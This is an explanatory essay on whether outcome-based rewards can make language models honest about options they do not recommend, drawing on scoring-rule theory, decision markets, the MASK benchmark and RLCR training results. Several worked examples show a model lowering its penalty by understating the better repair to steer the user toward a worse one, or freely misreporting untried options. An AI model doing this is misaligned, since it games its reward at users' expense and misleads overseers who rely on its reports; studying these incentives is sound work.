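# Can rewarding only recommended actions keep models honest about the alternatives?

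## What gets scored when a model recommends one option?

People ask language models for advice on practical choices, such as which supplier to hire or which fix to try on a broken program. The model usually recommends one option and often says something about the others, if only to explain why it didn't choose them. Developers can improve such recommendations by rewarding the model according to how the recommended option turns out. What the model said about the other options can't be checked this way, because nobody learns how they would have turned out. Whether this reward gives a model any reason to be honest about them is a question for information elicitation, the study of designing incentives so that people or programs report what they know. Frongillo and Waggoner (2024), in *Recent Trends in Information Elicitation*, trace the field's basic tool to a 1950 paper by Glenn Brier, who wanted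 a way to grade weather forecasts.

A machine has a fault and two possible repairs, A and B. A model believes that A would work with probability 0.5 and B with probability 0.25, and it recommends A. The user has time for one attempt and will replace the machine if it fails. The user tries A and sees whether the machine runs, but B is never tried.

The number the model gives for B still matters, partly because the user may overrule the recommendation. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (Della Penna, 2026) treats this as part of what makes something advice. In its account, an adviser reports to a "principal" (whoever receives the advice), who makes the decision and can reject the recommendation or combine it with others.

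Option A may also become unavailable because the part is out of stock. Suppose a new machine costs $1,000 and an attempt at B costs $150. If B works one time in four, trying it first lowers the expected cost from $1,000 to $900. If B works one time in twenty, trying it first raises the expected cost to $1,100. So if the model estimates 0.25 but reports 0.05, the user will scrap a machine that was worth trying to save by the model's own estimate. An overseer who reviews the choice afterwards also needs B's probability, and has only the model's report to rely on. If the report gives 0.5 for A and 0.45 for B, a small difference in price or safety could reasonably have tipped the decision to B. If it gives 0.05 for B, only a large difference could have.

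### Belief, report and choice

The *belief* is the pair of probabilities the model holds, 0.5 and 0.25. The *report* is the pair it states, and the *choice* is the repair it recommends. A model that believes 0.25 about B, reports 0.05 and recommends A has chosen well but reported falsely, and checking the choice would not reveal the false report. A model could also report both probabilities honestly but choose badly, recommending B because it is cheaper.

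Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that philosophers have no agreed theory of belief, and that developers usually cannot directly read whatever plays the role of belief inside a model. Developers who base rewards only on behaviour therefore cannot directly reward a match between a model's reports and its beliefs. They have to reward something observable and hope that this also makes the model honest.

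*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) measures honesty by comparing a model's belief with what it says under pressure to lie. The model's answer to a factual question counts as its belief if nothing in the prompt pushes it to deceive and the answer stays consistent across related questions. The researchers ask the neutral question three times, add two indirect questions for yes-or-no matters, and record "no belief" if the answers conflict.

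This is sensible, but it fits the repair case imperfectly. MASK counts explicit falsehoods but not withheld information, so a model that recommended A and said nothing about B would not count as lying. More seriously, if training has distorted what a model says about options it rejects, a neutral question about B may produce the same distorted number.

Honesty, then, means that the report matches the belief. Friedl and colleagues separate it from truthfulness, which means saying what is in fact true. Their formal definition calls an answer honest when it gives the value the speaker thinks most likely, and they note that a question about credences (degrees of belief) would need a different definition. The repair case needs one because the model's best guess about B is "it will fail" whether it puts the chance of success at 0.25 or at 0.05, so a best-guess standard would pass both reports.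 The difference between those reports matters to the user with $150 to spend, so honesty about B has to mean stating the chance the model actually believes, 0.25.

### Honesty and calibration

A forecaster is *calibrated* when its stated probabilities match how often the events occur. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (Hartline, Hu and Wu, 2025) gives the example of a network that assesses tumours. If the network is calibrated, 40% of the tumours to which it assigns a 40% chance of malignancy are malignant. Calibration can be checked without access to the forecaster's beliefs, but it is not a test of honesty, because a forecaster can have one without the other.

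A model can be honest without being calibrated. Friedl and colleagues describe a football referee who wrongly believes that his linesmen have taken bribes, so he discounts an accurate report and rules a good goal offside. He is still honest, because the call reflects what he believes. Similarly, a repair model that learned from manuals for an older machine could believe that B has a 0.25 chance of working and report 0.25, when B works six times in ten on the current machine.

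Suppose instead that half the machines are old and half are new, and that B works on 10% of the old ones and 40% of the new ones. The model knows these rates and can tell the machines apart, but it reports 0.25 for every machine. B does work on a quarter of all machines, so the reports are perfectly calibrated, but every one of them is dishonest. An attempt costs $150, so B is worth trying only if its chance of success is above 0.15, which is true of the new machines but not the old. Reporting 0.25 for both hides this difference from the user.

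Scoring a forecaster on calibration can make matters worse. Hartline and colleagues show that under every calibration measure known before theirs, a forecaster who always states the average has an error at least as low as one who varies the forecast from case to case. In one of their examples, the true chances are spread evenly between one third and two thirds. Under the most common measure, the error of a forecaster who says 0.5 every time shrinks towards zero as cases accumulate. An honest forecaster's error stays at one third or more, because no two honest forecasts are quite the same and the measure ends up comparing each with a single yes or no. Hartline and colleagues then construct a measure that favours the honest forecaster, but it still needs results, and there are none for repair B.

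A more knowledgeable model is not necessarily more honest. Ren and colleagues found that, across 27 models available by early 2025, the accuracy of a model's beliefs rose strongly with the computing power used to train it (a rank correlation of 0.87), while honesty under pressure tended to fall (−0.60).

### How a scoring rule makes honesty pay

A *scoring rule* is a formula that turns a stated probability and an observed result into a reward or a penalty. *Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules* (2014) describes it as a game against Nature in which the forecaster quotes probabilities, Nature reveals what happened, and the forecaster receives a penalty that depends on both. The rule is *proper* if quoting one's real belief minimizes the expected penalty, and *strictly proper* if every other quote gives a higher expected penalty.

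The word "strictly" matters because a rule can be proper without rewarding honesty. Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014) observe in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* that paying an expert $5 whatever happens is a proper rule. The expert gains nothing by lying, but loses nothing either.

Brier's rule is strictly proper. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the result, with the result coded 1 for success and 0 for failure, so a lower score is better. Write *p* for the forecaster's belief that a repair will work, *r* for the reported probability and *x* for the result. By the forecaster's own lights, *x* will be 1 with probability *p*, so the expected penalty is

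p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = r² − 2pr + p

= (r − p)² + p(1 − p).

The term p(1 − p) does not contain the report, so the forecaster cannot change it. The term (r − p)² is zero when the report equals the belief and positive otherwise, so only an honest report minimizes the expected penalty. A dishonest report increases the expected penalty by the square of its distance from the belief, so being off by 0.2 in either direction adds 0.04.

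This argument assumes that the result will be observed whatever the forecaster reports, and that the report doesn't affect the result. Both assumptions hold for tomorrow's rain, but neither holds when the report influences which repair the user tries.

It also assumes that the forecaster is *risk-neutral*, meaning that they care only about the average penalty or payment, not how widely it varies. Liu and Saona (2026), in *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents*, show what can go wrong otherwise. Suppose an analyst forecasts the chance that a project will succeed and is paid according to the Brier score, receiving 100 × [1 − (forecast − outcome)²] dollars, where the outcome is 1 for success and 0 for failure. The analyst believes the chance is 0.75. Reporting 0.75 pays $93.75 on success and $43.75 on failure, which averages $81.25 given that belief. Reporting 0.5 pays $75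 either way. A sufficiently cautious analyst will report 0.5 to get the certain $75.

Liu and Saona show how to adjust the payments when the analyst's degree of caution is known. When it is unknown, the rule has to be proper for every degree of caution. Leaving aside reports of complete certainty, the only such rules in their model either make payments that don't depend on the report or pay a fixed bonus when the outcome reported as more likely occurs. Such a bonus can get the analyst to reveal which outcome they think is more likely, but not its probability.

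The assumption is more plausible for language models than for people, because standard reinforcement learning (training by reward) aims to maximise expected reward. But a trained model may not behave like an ideal maximiser.

### Answer keys and single outcomes

Whether we can apply a scoring rule to repair B depends on what we learn afterwards. *Label feedback* reveals the right answer, so every option can be scored. In a multiple-choice quiz, for example, the answer key settles all four options, including the three the student did not pick. *Outcome feedback* reveals only how the chosen option turned out. Repairs work this way, and so do medical treatments, where a doctor sees how the patient fares on the prescribed drug but not on the alternative. Chen and colleagues give the example of a company that must invest in either solar or wind power and will never see the profit or loss from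 the one it doesn't pick.

Learning theory makes the same distinction. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) describes *full feedback*, in which a learner sees after each round the payoff that every action would have produced. In *bandit feedback*, named after slot machines, the learner sees only the payoff of the action it played, so it cannot directly assess the others.

Applying the Brier score to the two repairs shows the difference. Suppose a workshop has two identical faulty machines, so a technician can try A on one and B on the other and score both reports. In the ordinary case, the user tries only A. The expected penalties in each case, given beliefs of 0.5 and 0.25, are as follows.

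| Report for A | Report for B | Both results seen | Only A's result seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 (honest) | 0.4375 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.4775 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.4775 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | 0.25 | 0.4775 | 0.29 |

When the results for both repairs are observed, each lie adds 0.04 to the model's expected penalty. When only A's result is observed, a lie about A still adds 0.04, but a lie about B adds nothing. The model can understate B's chances at 0.05 or overstate them at 0.45, and its expected penalty stays at 0.25 as long as the user still chooses A. The penalty for B is fixed, like the flat $5 fee, but at zero. This example holds the user's choice fixed. The problem is worse when a report can change which repair the user tries, because it then also changes which penalty the model faces. The impossibility proofs about such rewards start from this case.

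Having somebody grade the report on B anyway would not fill the gap, because a grader who has not seen B tried can only compare the report with a guess. In Friedl and colleagues' terms, B's result is *latent* for the developers, meaning that they do not observe it, so no reward they design can depend on it directly.

The two main ways of training language models by reward differ in which outputs they reward. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) rewards outputs that score well with a reward model, a separate predictor that developers fit to people's choices between pairs of responses. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) gives an output a reward of 1 if an automatic checker finds it correct and 0 otherwise. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) note in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that many RLHF methods treat the task as a bandit problem, with the prompt as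 the situation and the whole response as the action.

In RLHF, what the model says about B is at least part of what gets scored, because the reward model reads the full response. But it scores the remark about B by how people tend to judge responses of that kind. A rater who has never seen B tried may well prefer a confident dismissal of it to an honest "one chance in four". (The "rejected response" in a preference pair is something else again: a text that a rater liked less, and not a repair that the model decided against.)

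If the checker looks only at the final answer, RLVR doesn't score what the model says about option B, the one it didn't recommend. This is true even on a four-option quiz, where the developers have the full answer key and could use it to score all four options. A model that picks a wrong option gets a 0, which doesn't indicate which of the other three was right or reflect the probabilities the model gave them.

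## Can any reward based on the chosen option make honesty about the others pay?

Under the Brier score, a model could misreport repair B without losing reward as long as the user tried repair A. Othman and Sandholm (2010), in *Decision Rules and Decision Markets*, proved that no other formula can fix this, even if the reward for A's result also depends on what the model said about B. Their setting matches the repair case. A forecaster states a chance of success for each option, and a *decision rule* turns this report into a choice. The forecaster's reward can depend on the whole report, the option taken and whether that option succeeded. A decision rule is *deterministic* if the same report always leads to the same choice. The obvious deterministic rule, which Othman and Sandholm call the max rule, takes the option with the highest reported chance of success.

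### Why no formula works

Suppose some scoring rule did make honesty strictly best, and compare two models. One believes that A would work with probability 0.5 and B with probability 0.25. Call this pair of beliefs *p*. The other believes 0.5 and 0.05, which we can call *q*. Under the max rule the user tries A whichever pair a model reports. Write V(p, q) for the reward that a model with beliefs *p* expects if it reports *q*. If honesty is strictly best for both models, then

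V(p, p) > V(p, q) and V(q, q) > V(q, p).

But only A's result can affect the reward, and both models assign it the same probabilities. Each report therefore has the same expected reward for both models, so V(p, p) = V(q, p) and V(p, q) = V(q, q). Substituting these into the first inequality gives V(q, p) > V(q, q), which contradicts the second. If the formula gives extra reward for reporting 0.25 for B, a model whose actual estimate is 0.05 can get the same extra reward by reporting 0.25.

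The proof requires two reports that lead to the same choice and give the chosen option the same probability, but differ on another option. Every deterministic rule has such a pair. Suppose there are two options, A and B, and each probability can take one of ten values, so there are a hundred possible reports. If every report leading to A gave A a different probability, at most ten reports could lead to A. Likewise, at most ten could lead to B. That would leave at least eighty reports with no choice, but the rule must choose an option for every report.

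Chen and colleagues proved a version that also covers random choice. They wanted honesty to be the best report whatever the decision maker ends up doing, because in a market other people's reports may settle the decision. Suppose the decision maker ends up giving B no chance, and two forecasters' beliefs differ only on B. Each report then has the same expected reward for both forecasters, so any report that is best for one is also best for the other, and it can't be honest for both. A decision rule therefore needs full support, meaning that every option has some chance of being taken whatever the reports. Full support is also sufficient, provided the designer weights the scores to make up for rarely taken options.

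Choosing at random doesn't help if B has no chance of being chosen. A user who tosses a coin between two favourite repairs learns nothing about a third. Chen and Kash (2011) showed in *Information Elicitation for Decision Making* that the impossibility covers such cases too. It applies to any rule under which the forecaster can change the numbers for an excluded option without affecting the decision.

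A narrow exception exists when a single forecaster's report determines the choice. Suppose the user picks each repair with a probability proportional to its reported chance of success, so that reports of 0.5 for repair A and 0.25 for repair B give them probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3. This rule lacks full support, because a report of exactly zero excludes a repair, yet Chen and Kash found a strictly proper score for it. Chen and colleagues later proved that in every such exception, any report that excludes an option has reports arbitrarily close to it that exclude none. They doubted that the exception would be useful in practice.

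### When lying changes the choice

In the proof, the user tried A whichever of the two reports the model gave. A model that can change the user's choice has more to gain from lying, and an ordinary accuracy score can reward it for steering the user to the worse repair. Othman and Sandholm give an example, which *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) applies to AI predictors. Their example uses the same beliefs as the repair case, 0.5 for A and 0.25 for B. The reward is 1 plus the base-10 logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what actually happened, with the 1 added only to keep the numbers positive.

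An honest model reports 0.5 for A and 0.25 for B, the user tries A, and the expected reward is 1 + log 0.5, or about 0.70. If the model instead reports 0.2 for A and stays honest about B, the user tries B, and the expected reward rises to 1 + 0.25 × log 0.25 + 0.75 × log 0.75, or about 0.756. The dishonest report also does better under the Brier score, where a lower penalty is better.

| Report for A | Report for B | Repair tried | Expected log score | Expected Brier penalty |
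|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (honest) | 0.25 (honest) | A | 0.699 | 0.25 |
| 0.2 | 0.25 (honest) | B | 0.756 | 0.1875 |
| 0.5 (honest) | 0.6 | B | 0.646 | 0.31 |

The model gains by making A, the better repair, look worse than it is. It isn't penalized for this lie because the user never tries A and so never finds out. Exaggerating B also changes the choice, but then the user tries B and sees the result, and the model is penalized for the false number.

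Both scores are strictly proper for any single event, but they fail here because the report determines which repair the user tries. The expected Brier penalty includes the term *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the chance that the repair works. No report can change this term when the event is fixed, but here the forecaster can lower it by steering the user from repair A to repair B. The term is 0.25 for A, which works half the time, and 0.1875 for B, which works a quarter of the time, because the failure of a poor repair is easier to predict. If an attempt at either repair costs $150 and a new machine costs $1,000, the switch raises the user's expected cost from $650 to $900.

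The problem extends beyond this example. Under either score, an honest forecast earns more on average the further the chance of success is from one half. With two repairs, the model therefore gains by steering the user to the worse one whenever the chances of success it assigns to them add up to less than 1. This is always the case when it believes each repair is more likely to fail than to work. If the list had ten such repairs, the model would do best to recommend the worst one.

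The gap can be larger when there are more than two possible outcomes. In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer consider a best action with *m* equally likely outcomes and a second action that is certain to turn out badly. They score the expert with a version of Brier's rule in which higher is better. An honest forecast scores 1/*m* on average for the best action and 1 for the bad one, so with four possible outcomes, an expert who recommends the certain failure scores four times as much on average.

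### Honesty about the chosen option only

Since no score can be strictly proper for a deterministic decision rule, Othman and Sandholm used a weaker property. A score is *quasi-strictly proper* for a decision rule if honesty is strictly best for the option taken and lying about the other options brings no gain. The user would then learn the model's true belief about the repair they are about to try, but would have no such assurance about the other repairs.

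Chen and Kash had to correct the definition to deal with ties. Suppose a model believes each repair has a 0.5 chance of working, but reports 0.4 for A and 0.5 for B. The user tries B, and the model earns what an honest report would have earned. It loses nothing by lying about A, even though the user might have tried A after an honest report. Chen and Kash's definition therefore requires a strict loss only for lies about an option that the user might take *after* the false report. In this example that option is B, which the model reported honestly.

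Even with only the weaker property, a proper score for a deterministic rule cannot depend on reports about untaken options, as Othman and Sandholm proved. Chen and Kash extended the result to random rules. The two models from the first proof show why, this time without assuming that honesty is strictly best. Both believe 0.5 about A, but one believes *p* about B and the other believes *q*. If reporting *p* had a higher expected reward than reporting *q*, the model that believes *q* would gain by reporting *p*. If *q* had the higher expected reward, the other model would gain by reporting *q*. A proper score allows neither, so the expected reward cannot depend on which of the two numbers is reported for B.

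A designer who tries to get around this will do harm. Suppose an overseer suspects that models rate rejected repairs too low, and adds a small bonus that grows with the number reported for B. The bonus changes the reports without making them more informative, because a model whose estimate for B is 0.25 will now report 0.45, and so will a model whose estimate is 0.05.

The log and Brier scores fail even the weaker test, as the steering example showed. Both are *symmetric*, meaning they treat the options alike and treat success and failure alike. A forecast that gives success a probability of 0.8 gets the same score when the option succeeds as a forecast that gives failure a probability of 0.8 gets when it fails. Othman and Sandholm proved that no symmetric score is quasi-strictly proper for the max rule.

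An honest model's expected reward depends on the chosen option's chance of success. A model can always steer the user from a better option to a worse one by understating the better one, so to remove any gain from doing this, the honest model's expected reward must never fall as the chance of success rises. By symmetry, that reward must also be the same at 0.25 and 0.75, so it must be constant between them. The same argument applies to 0.1 and 0.9, and to every other pair that adds up to 1, so the reward is constant everywhere.

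If the expected reward for honesty is the same whatever the model believes, the model has no reason to be honest even about the option it takes. The expected reward from a fixed report is the model's probability of success times the reward for success, plus one minus that probability times the reward for failure. Plotted against the probability, this is a straight line. If honesty were strictly best, the line for the report 0.5 would touch the honest reward at a probability of 0.5 and lie below it everywhere else. This is impossible when the honest reward is a level line, because a straight line that meets it at 0.5 must either cross it or coincide with it.

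An asymmetric score, which gives a higher reward when the chosen option succeeds, can be quasi-strictly proper, and Othman and Sandholm constructed one. The designer of such a score has to specify which outcomes are good. This is trivial when the only outcomes are that a machine runs or does not. Hudson is concerned with predictors that advise on much broader decisions. For these, a symmetric score would spare the designer from ranking every possible outcome, which he considers one of the famously difficult parts of AI alignment.

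Later summaries sometimes drop this condition. *Decision-Relevant Predictions* (Hudson, Sosis and Petrov, 2026) credits Othman and Sandholm with showing that a decision maker cannot use a single agent's predictions to take the best available action deterministically. The theorems rule this out only for symmetric scores. With an asymmetric score, the user can get both the best action and an honest prediction for it. Under deterministic choice, however, no score can create a strict incentive for honesty about the other actions.

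### How far the report on B can stray

Suppose the designer has found a quasi-strictly proper score for the max rule, and the model's true estimates are 0.5 for A and 0.25 for B. If the model reports A honestly, it can report any number for B from zero up to just under 0.5 without changing its expected reward.

If the model raises B above A, to 0.6 for example, the user tries B and the model loses reward for two reasons. Chen and Kash's proof, which covers a large family of these scores, separates the loss from misreporting B, the option the user tries, from the loss that arises because B is worse than A. Understating A to 0.2 brings only the second loss, since the report on B is honest, but that is enough to leave the model worse off than if it had been honest about both. So a score of this kind discourages the model from lying about which option is best or about that option's number.

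The free range for B includes numbers on both sides of 0.15, the chance of success above which an attempt is worth its $150 cost. The range widens as the model's estimate for the recommended option rises. If its estimate for A is 0.9, it can report any number up to 0.9 for B.

When there are several rejected options, the reward doesn't even ensure that the model ranks them honestly. Suppose there is a third repair, C, that the model believes has a 0.4 chance of working. The model can report 0.45 for B and 0.05 for C without lowering its score. If the part for A turns out to be out of stock, the user will try B, the worse of the two remaining repairs.

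None of this gives the model a reason to lie about B, since an honest report still earns as much reward as any other. But because some dishonest reports earn just as much, any other influence on training, however slight, can determine what the model says. If raters mildly preferred confident dismissals, for example, nothing in the outcome reward would offset that preference.

A model can also mislead by leaving out detail. Hudson and colleagues study a forecaster that decides how finely to describe the possible outcomes. In their example, a firm either keeps its old software or installs a new version. The firm values the four possible results at 10 (exceeds the target), 9 (meets it), 5 (minor failure) and 0 (major failure). The old software has a 25% chance of a minor failure and a 5% chance of a major one, while the new version has a 5% chance of a minor failure and a 20% chance of a major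 one. When the forecaster reports the probabilities of all four results, the old software is worth 7.6 on average and the new one 7.45. If it accurately reports only the total chances of success and failure, and the firm splits each total evenly between its two results, the old software appears to be worth 7.4 and the new one 7.75, so the firm switches.

Hudson and colleagues prove that no score can generally make a single forecaster supply the detail that matters to a decision. Sometimes the decision requires only the crudest description. A score that favours simplicity must give that description the top mark in such cases, or the forecaster will never offer it. But the forecaster can then also get the top mark with the crudest description when it leaves out something important. The decision maker cannot tell the two cases apart, because the missing information may concern the action they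 did not take.

### Bets on options nobody takes

Economists came to this problem through betting markets. In the 1990s, Robin Hanson proposed that organisations consult *decision markets*, in which people bet on what each possible decision would lead to. The early proposal *Policy Markets* gives the example of bets on whether the United States would go to war if Bill Clinton were elected, with the bets called off if he were not. Once the decision maker has acted, the market for that action pays out and the other markets return the stakes.

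Voiding the other bets means that traders earn nothing for correcting the price of an action that nobody takes. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with a company choosing between solar and wind power. The market currently gives solar a 2/3 chance of profit and wind a 2/5 chance. The last expert to trade agrees about wind but believes that solar's chance is only 1/3. The market pays experts for how much they improve on the existing forecast, as measured by a strictly proper quadratic score.

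If the expert corrects the forecast for solar to 1/3 and leaves wind alone, the company invests in wind. The expert earns nothing, because the bets on solar are void and the forecast for wind hasn't changed. If the expert also claims that wind has no chance of profit, the company invests in solar, and the expert earns an average of 2/9 for correcting solar's forecast. The company then has a 1/3 chance of profit instead of the 2/5 chance it would have had with wind.

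In that example the expert understates the better option, but a trader can also gain by overstating the worse one, even under the asymmetric score that keeps a single forecaster honest about the option taken. Chen and Kash give a case from Othman and Sandholm in which a trader believes that two actions would succeed with probabilities 0.8 and 0.75, while the market prices are 0.8 and 0.3. Correcting the second price to 0.75 earns the trader nothing, because the decision maker will still take the first action. If the trader raises it to 0.81 instead, the decision maker will take the second action, and the trader will earn most of the reward for correcting the price from 0.3 to 0.75 despite slightly overshooting.

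This lie is also safe, because the trader just gets nothing if someone later shifts the decision back to the first action. Later traders with similar beliefs have no reason to correct the 0.81, so the false price can survive until the decision. Othman and Sandholm proved that every score for the max rule allows similar manipulation in a market. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, by Chen, Kash and colleagues, extended this result to all decision rules without full support.

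Voided bets can distort prices even when nobody is trying to mislead. In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson discusses a case with two coins, where the organisers will flip whichever coin has the higher price and a bet on it pays $1 for heads. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B always lands on the same side, and there is a 59% chance that this side is heads. Before the market closes, the organisers reveal which side it is. A bet on B is void unless they flip B, and they almost certainly won't flip it if it always lands tails. Traders therefore bid its price far above 59 cents before the reveal. Hanson attributes the error to new information arriving after the price but before the decision. Traders can avoid it if they know when the decision is coming and have the decision maker's information. Those precautions don't remove the incentive to lie in the solar and wind example.

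### What the theorems assume

The impossibility results for deterministic choice apply to one forecaster who cares only about the reward and a decision maker who learns nothing about the untried options. Each of these conditions can fail. A decision maker can sometimes choose at random, and a designer can score several forecasters against one another, which changes what each gains by lying.

Chen and Kash assume that the expert cares which action the decision maker takes only because it affects the score. A mechanic who earns a commission on the part for B violates this assumption. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011), by Craig Boutilier, deals with such advisers by compensating them for what they lose when the decision goes against them. But in his model, the event that the expert predicts does not depend on the decision, so the problem of the untried option does not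 arise. An adviser who values honesty for its own sake also violates the assumption, and the theorems give no reason to expect such an adviser to lie.

The assumption about evidence matters most for repair B. Wang and Pfeiffer (2023) drop it in *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets*. Their decision maker has her own noisy signal of how an action would turn out, and she asks the experts to predict that signal instead of the result. She scores them against the signal whatever she decides, so she can always take the action that looks best. In their simulations, the signal is 1 with probability 2/3 if the action would succeed and 1/3 if it would fail. Experts trained this way, together with a decision maker who learned to use their forecasts, did about as well as a statistical model with access to everyone's information.

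A cheap bench test of B with the same reliability would work similarly for the repairs. A model that believes 0.25 about B expects a positive reading with probability 0.25 × 2/3 + 0.75 × 1/3, or about 0.417. A model that believes 0.05 expects one with probability 0.35. If the first model reports 0.05, its expected Brier penalty on the test result rises by about 0.0044. If the user had tried B itself, the same lie would have added 0.04, nine times as much. A weak test therefore gives a weak incentive, but honesty still has a strictly lower expected penalty as long as somebody runs the test even when the user chooses A.

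## Can one reward secure both the best choice and honest confidence in it?

Othman and Sandholm's asymmetric score combines Brier's squared error with a bonus of 1 for success. If the model reports a probability *r* for the option that the user takes, it earns 1 − (1 − r)² when the option succeeds and −r² when it fails. A model that believes the chance of success is *p* therefore expects

p[1 − (1 − r)²] + (1 − p)(−r²) = 2pr − r²

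= p² − (r − p)².

The term (r − p)² works as it did under the Brier score, so any misstatement lowers the model's expected reward by the square of its size. The term p² is an honest model's expected reward, and it rises with the chance of success. That reward is 0.25 if the user tries repair A, to which the model assigns a 0.5 chance of working, but only 0.0625 if the user tries repair B, to which it assigns a 0.25 chance.

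Under a pure Brier penalty, the model gained by understating A as 0.2 so that the user would try B. With the bonus, the same lie lowers its expected reward from 0.25 to 0.0625. Overstating B as 0.6 lowers it further, to 2 × 0.25 × 0.6 − 0.6² = −0.06.

### The same rule in language-model training

Fifteen years later, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, proposed a reward for training models that reason in writing before they answer. They wanted to fix a weakness of RLVR, which gives a lucky guess the same reward as a well-founded answer. In their method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), the model gives an answer and a confidence *r* between 0 and 1. Write *c* for correctness, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The reward is

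c − (r − c)².

The reward is 1 − (1 − r)² for a right answer and −r² for a wrong one, so it is Othman and Sandholm's rule with "the answer is correct" in place of "the repair works".

Damani and colleagues prove two things about this reward. For any given answer, the expected reward is highest when the stated confidence equals the answer's chance of being correct. Among answers whose stated confidence meets that condition, the expected reward is highest for the one most likely to be correct. Both results follow from the formula for the expected reward, p² − (r − p)², where p is the answer's chance of being correct and r is the stated confidence.

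Their proof also covers other scoring rules. Suppose a right answer earns a bonus λ, and a proper scoring rule sets the penalty for the stated confidence r. When r is low, a right answer incurs a larger penalty than a wrong one, because low confidence is a forecast that the answer is wrong. The bonus must be at least as large as this difference at every confidence level, or the model can gain by giving a worse answer. Under the Brier score the difference is 1 − 2r, which never exceeds 1, so a bonus of 1 is enough. Under the logarithmic score it is log((1 − r)/r), which grows without limit as r approaches zero, so no finite bonus is enough.

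A fixed answer to a fixed question is either right or wrong, but Damani and colleagues note that a predictor with limited information or computing power can still be uncertain which. The theorem then gives an ideal maximiser of expected reward an incentive to state its actual belief about the chance that the answer is correct. The experiments can measure whether stated confidence is calibrated, but not whether it matches the model's actual belief.

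For the main experiments, they trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with about 7 billion parameters. The training algorithm sampled 32 responses to each question and made those with above-average rewards more likely. One training set had 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which each require facts from two paragraphs. Each question came with eight paragraphs. The researchers removed one relevant paragraph for a third of the questions and both for another third, so the model often had good reason to be unsure. The other training set had 15,000 maths problems with numerical answers.

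The table compares the original model with versions trained by RLVR and RLCR. The *expected calibration error* is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across ten groups of answers, which are grouped by stated confidence and weighted by size.

| Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy: original | RLVR | RLCR | Calibration error: original | RLVR | RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | HotpotQA | 39.7% | 63.0% | 62.1% | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.03 |
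| HotpotQA | Six other datasets | 53.3% | 53.9% | 56.2% | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Maths | Maths | 56.1% | 72.9% | 72.7% | 0.39 | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| Maths | Five other datasets | 47.8% | 52.5% | 50.9% | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.25 |

On the kind of question it was trained on, the RLCR model was almost as accurate as the RLVR model and much better calibrated. On other datasets, RLVR made calibration worse than before training, while RLCR improved it. Even so, a calibration error of 0.21 or 0.25 is large for anyone who wants to act on the model's confidence estimates.

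The calibration error of 0.03 on HotpotQA also makes the RLCR model look better at telling right answers from wrong ones than it is. A model that was right 62% of the time and stated 0.62 for every answer would have a calibration error of about zero. Its Brier score would be 0.62 × 0.38, or about 0.24. The RLCR model's was 0.21, only somewhat better. Given one right answer and one wrong answer, the RLCR model had more confidence in the right one 69% of the time. The RLVR model did so 50% of the time, no better than chance.

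Little of RLCR's improvement came from its prompt, which asked the model to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence. The same instructions reduced the RLVR model's error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34, and the RLCR model's error was still just 0.09 when it was told to skip the analysis.

### Selling shares in the result

Oesterheld and Conitzer worked out what form a reward must take if it never favours a worse recommendation. In their setup, an expert recommends an action and predicts its outcome, and the user follows the recommendation. Each outcome has a *utility*, a number that measures how much the user values it. They proved that the expected utility of the recommended action is the only fact about its outcome that such a reward can strictly elicit.

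If the machine either runs or doesn't, the expected utility determines the probability of success, so no information is lost. But suppose the repaired machine can also run at half speed, which is worth half as much to the user. The model assigns repair A a 10% chance of full speed, an 80% chance of half speed and a 10% chance of failure, but it could report 40%, 20% and 40% instead. Both forecasts have the same expected utility, so the false report doesn't lower the model's expected reward, even though the user may want to know the true chance of failure to decide whether to keep a replacement ready.

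Two repairs can be worth the same on average but have different spreads of outcomes. If an honest model expected a higher reward for recommending one of them, it would still recommend that repair when the other was very slightly better. An honest model must therefore expect the same reward for every repair of equal value. The straight-line argument that ruled out symmetric scores then applies. As the true probabilities shift between forecasts of equal value, the expected reward for honest reporting stays constant, while the expected reward for a fixed report follows a straight line. The two are equal where the fixed report is honest, and the line can't rise above the constant on either side, so it must be constant too, and every report with the right expected utility earns the same expected reward.

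Oesterheld and Conitzer also show that any such reward amounts to giving or selling the expert shares in the result. In the repair case, a share pays $1 if the recommended repair works. Multiplying out the RLCR reward gives

2rc − r²,

so a model that reports *r* buys 2r shares for a total price of r². The first sliver of a share costs almost nothing, and the price rises steadily until it reaches $1 at two shares. At any point, the price of the next sliver equals the *r* that the model would be reporting if it stopped there.

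A model that believes A has a 0.5 chance of working values each share at 50 cents. It buys until the price reaches 50 cents, paying a total of 25 cents for one share, and expects a profit of 25 cents. If it recommended B, it would buy half a share for 6.25 cents and expect a profit of 6.25 cents. Both repairs have the same price list, so the model does best by recommending the repair whose shares it values more, and the price at which it stops buying reveals its belief.

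RLVR gives the model the same reward for a correct answer whatever confidence it states, so the model gains from being right but has no reason to reveal how likely it is to be right. The equivalent in Oesterheld and Conitzer is a consultant who receives a fixed stake in the firm.

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, reach the same formula by imagining users who differ in how much risk they will accept. Each user takes the model's answer only if its stated confidence meets their threshold. The penalty for a wrong answer, relative to declining to answer, is larger for users with higher thresholds. Averaging the rewards over thresholds spread evenly from 0 to 1 gives 2rc − r².

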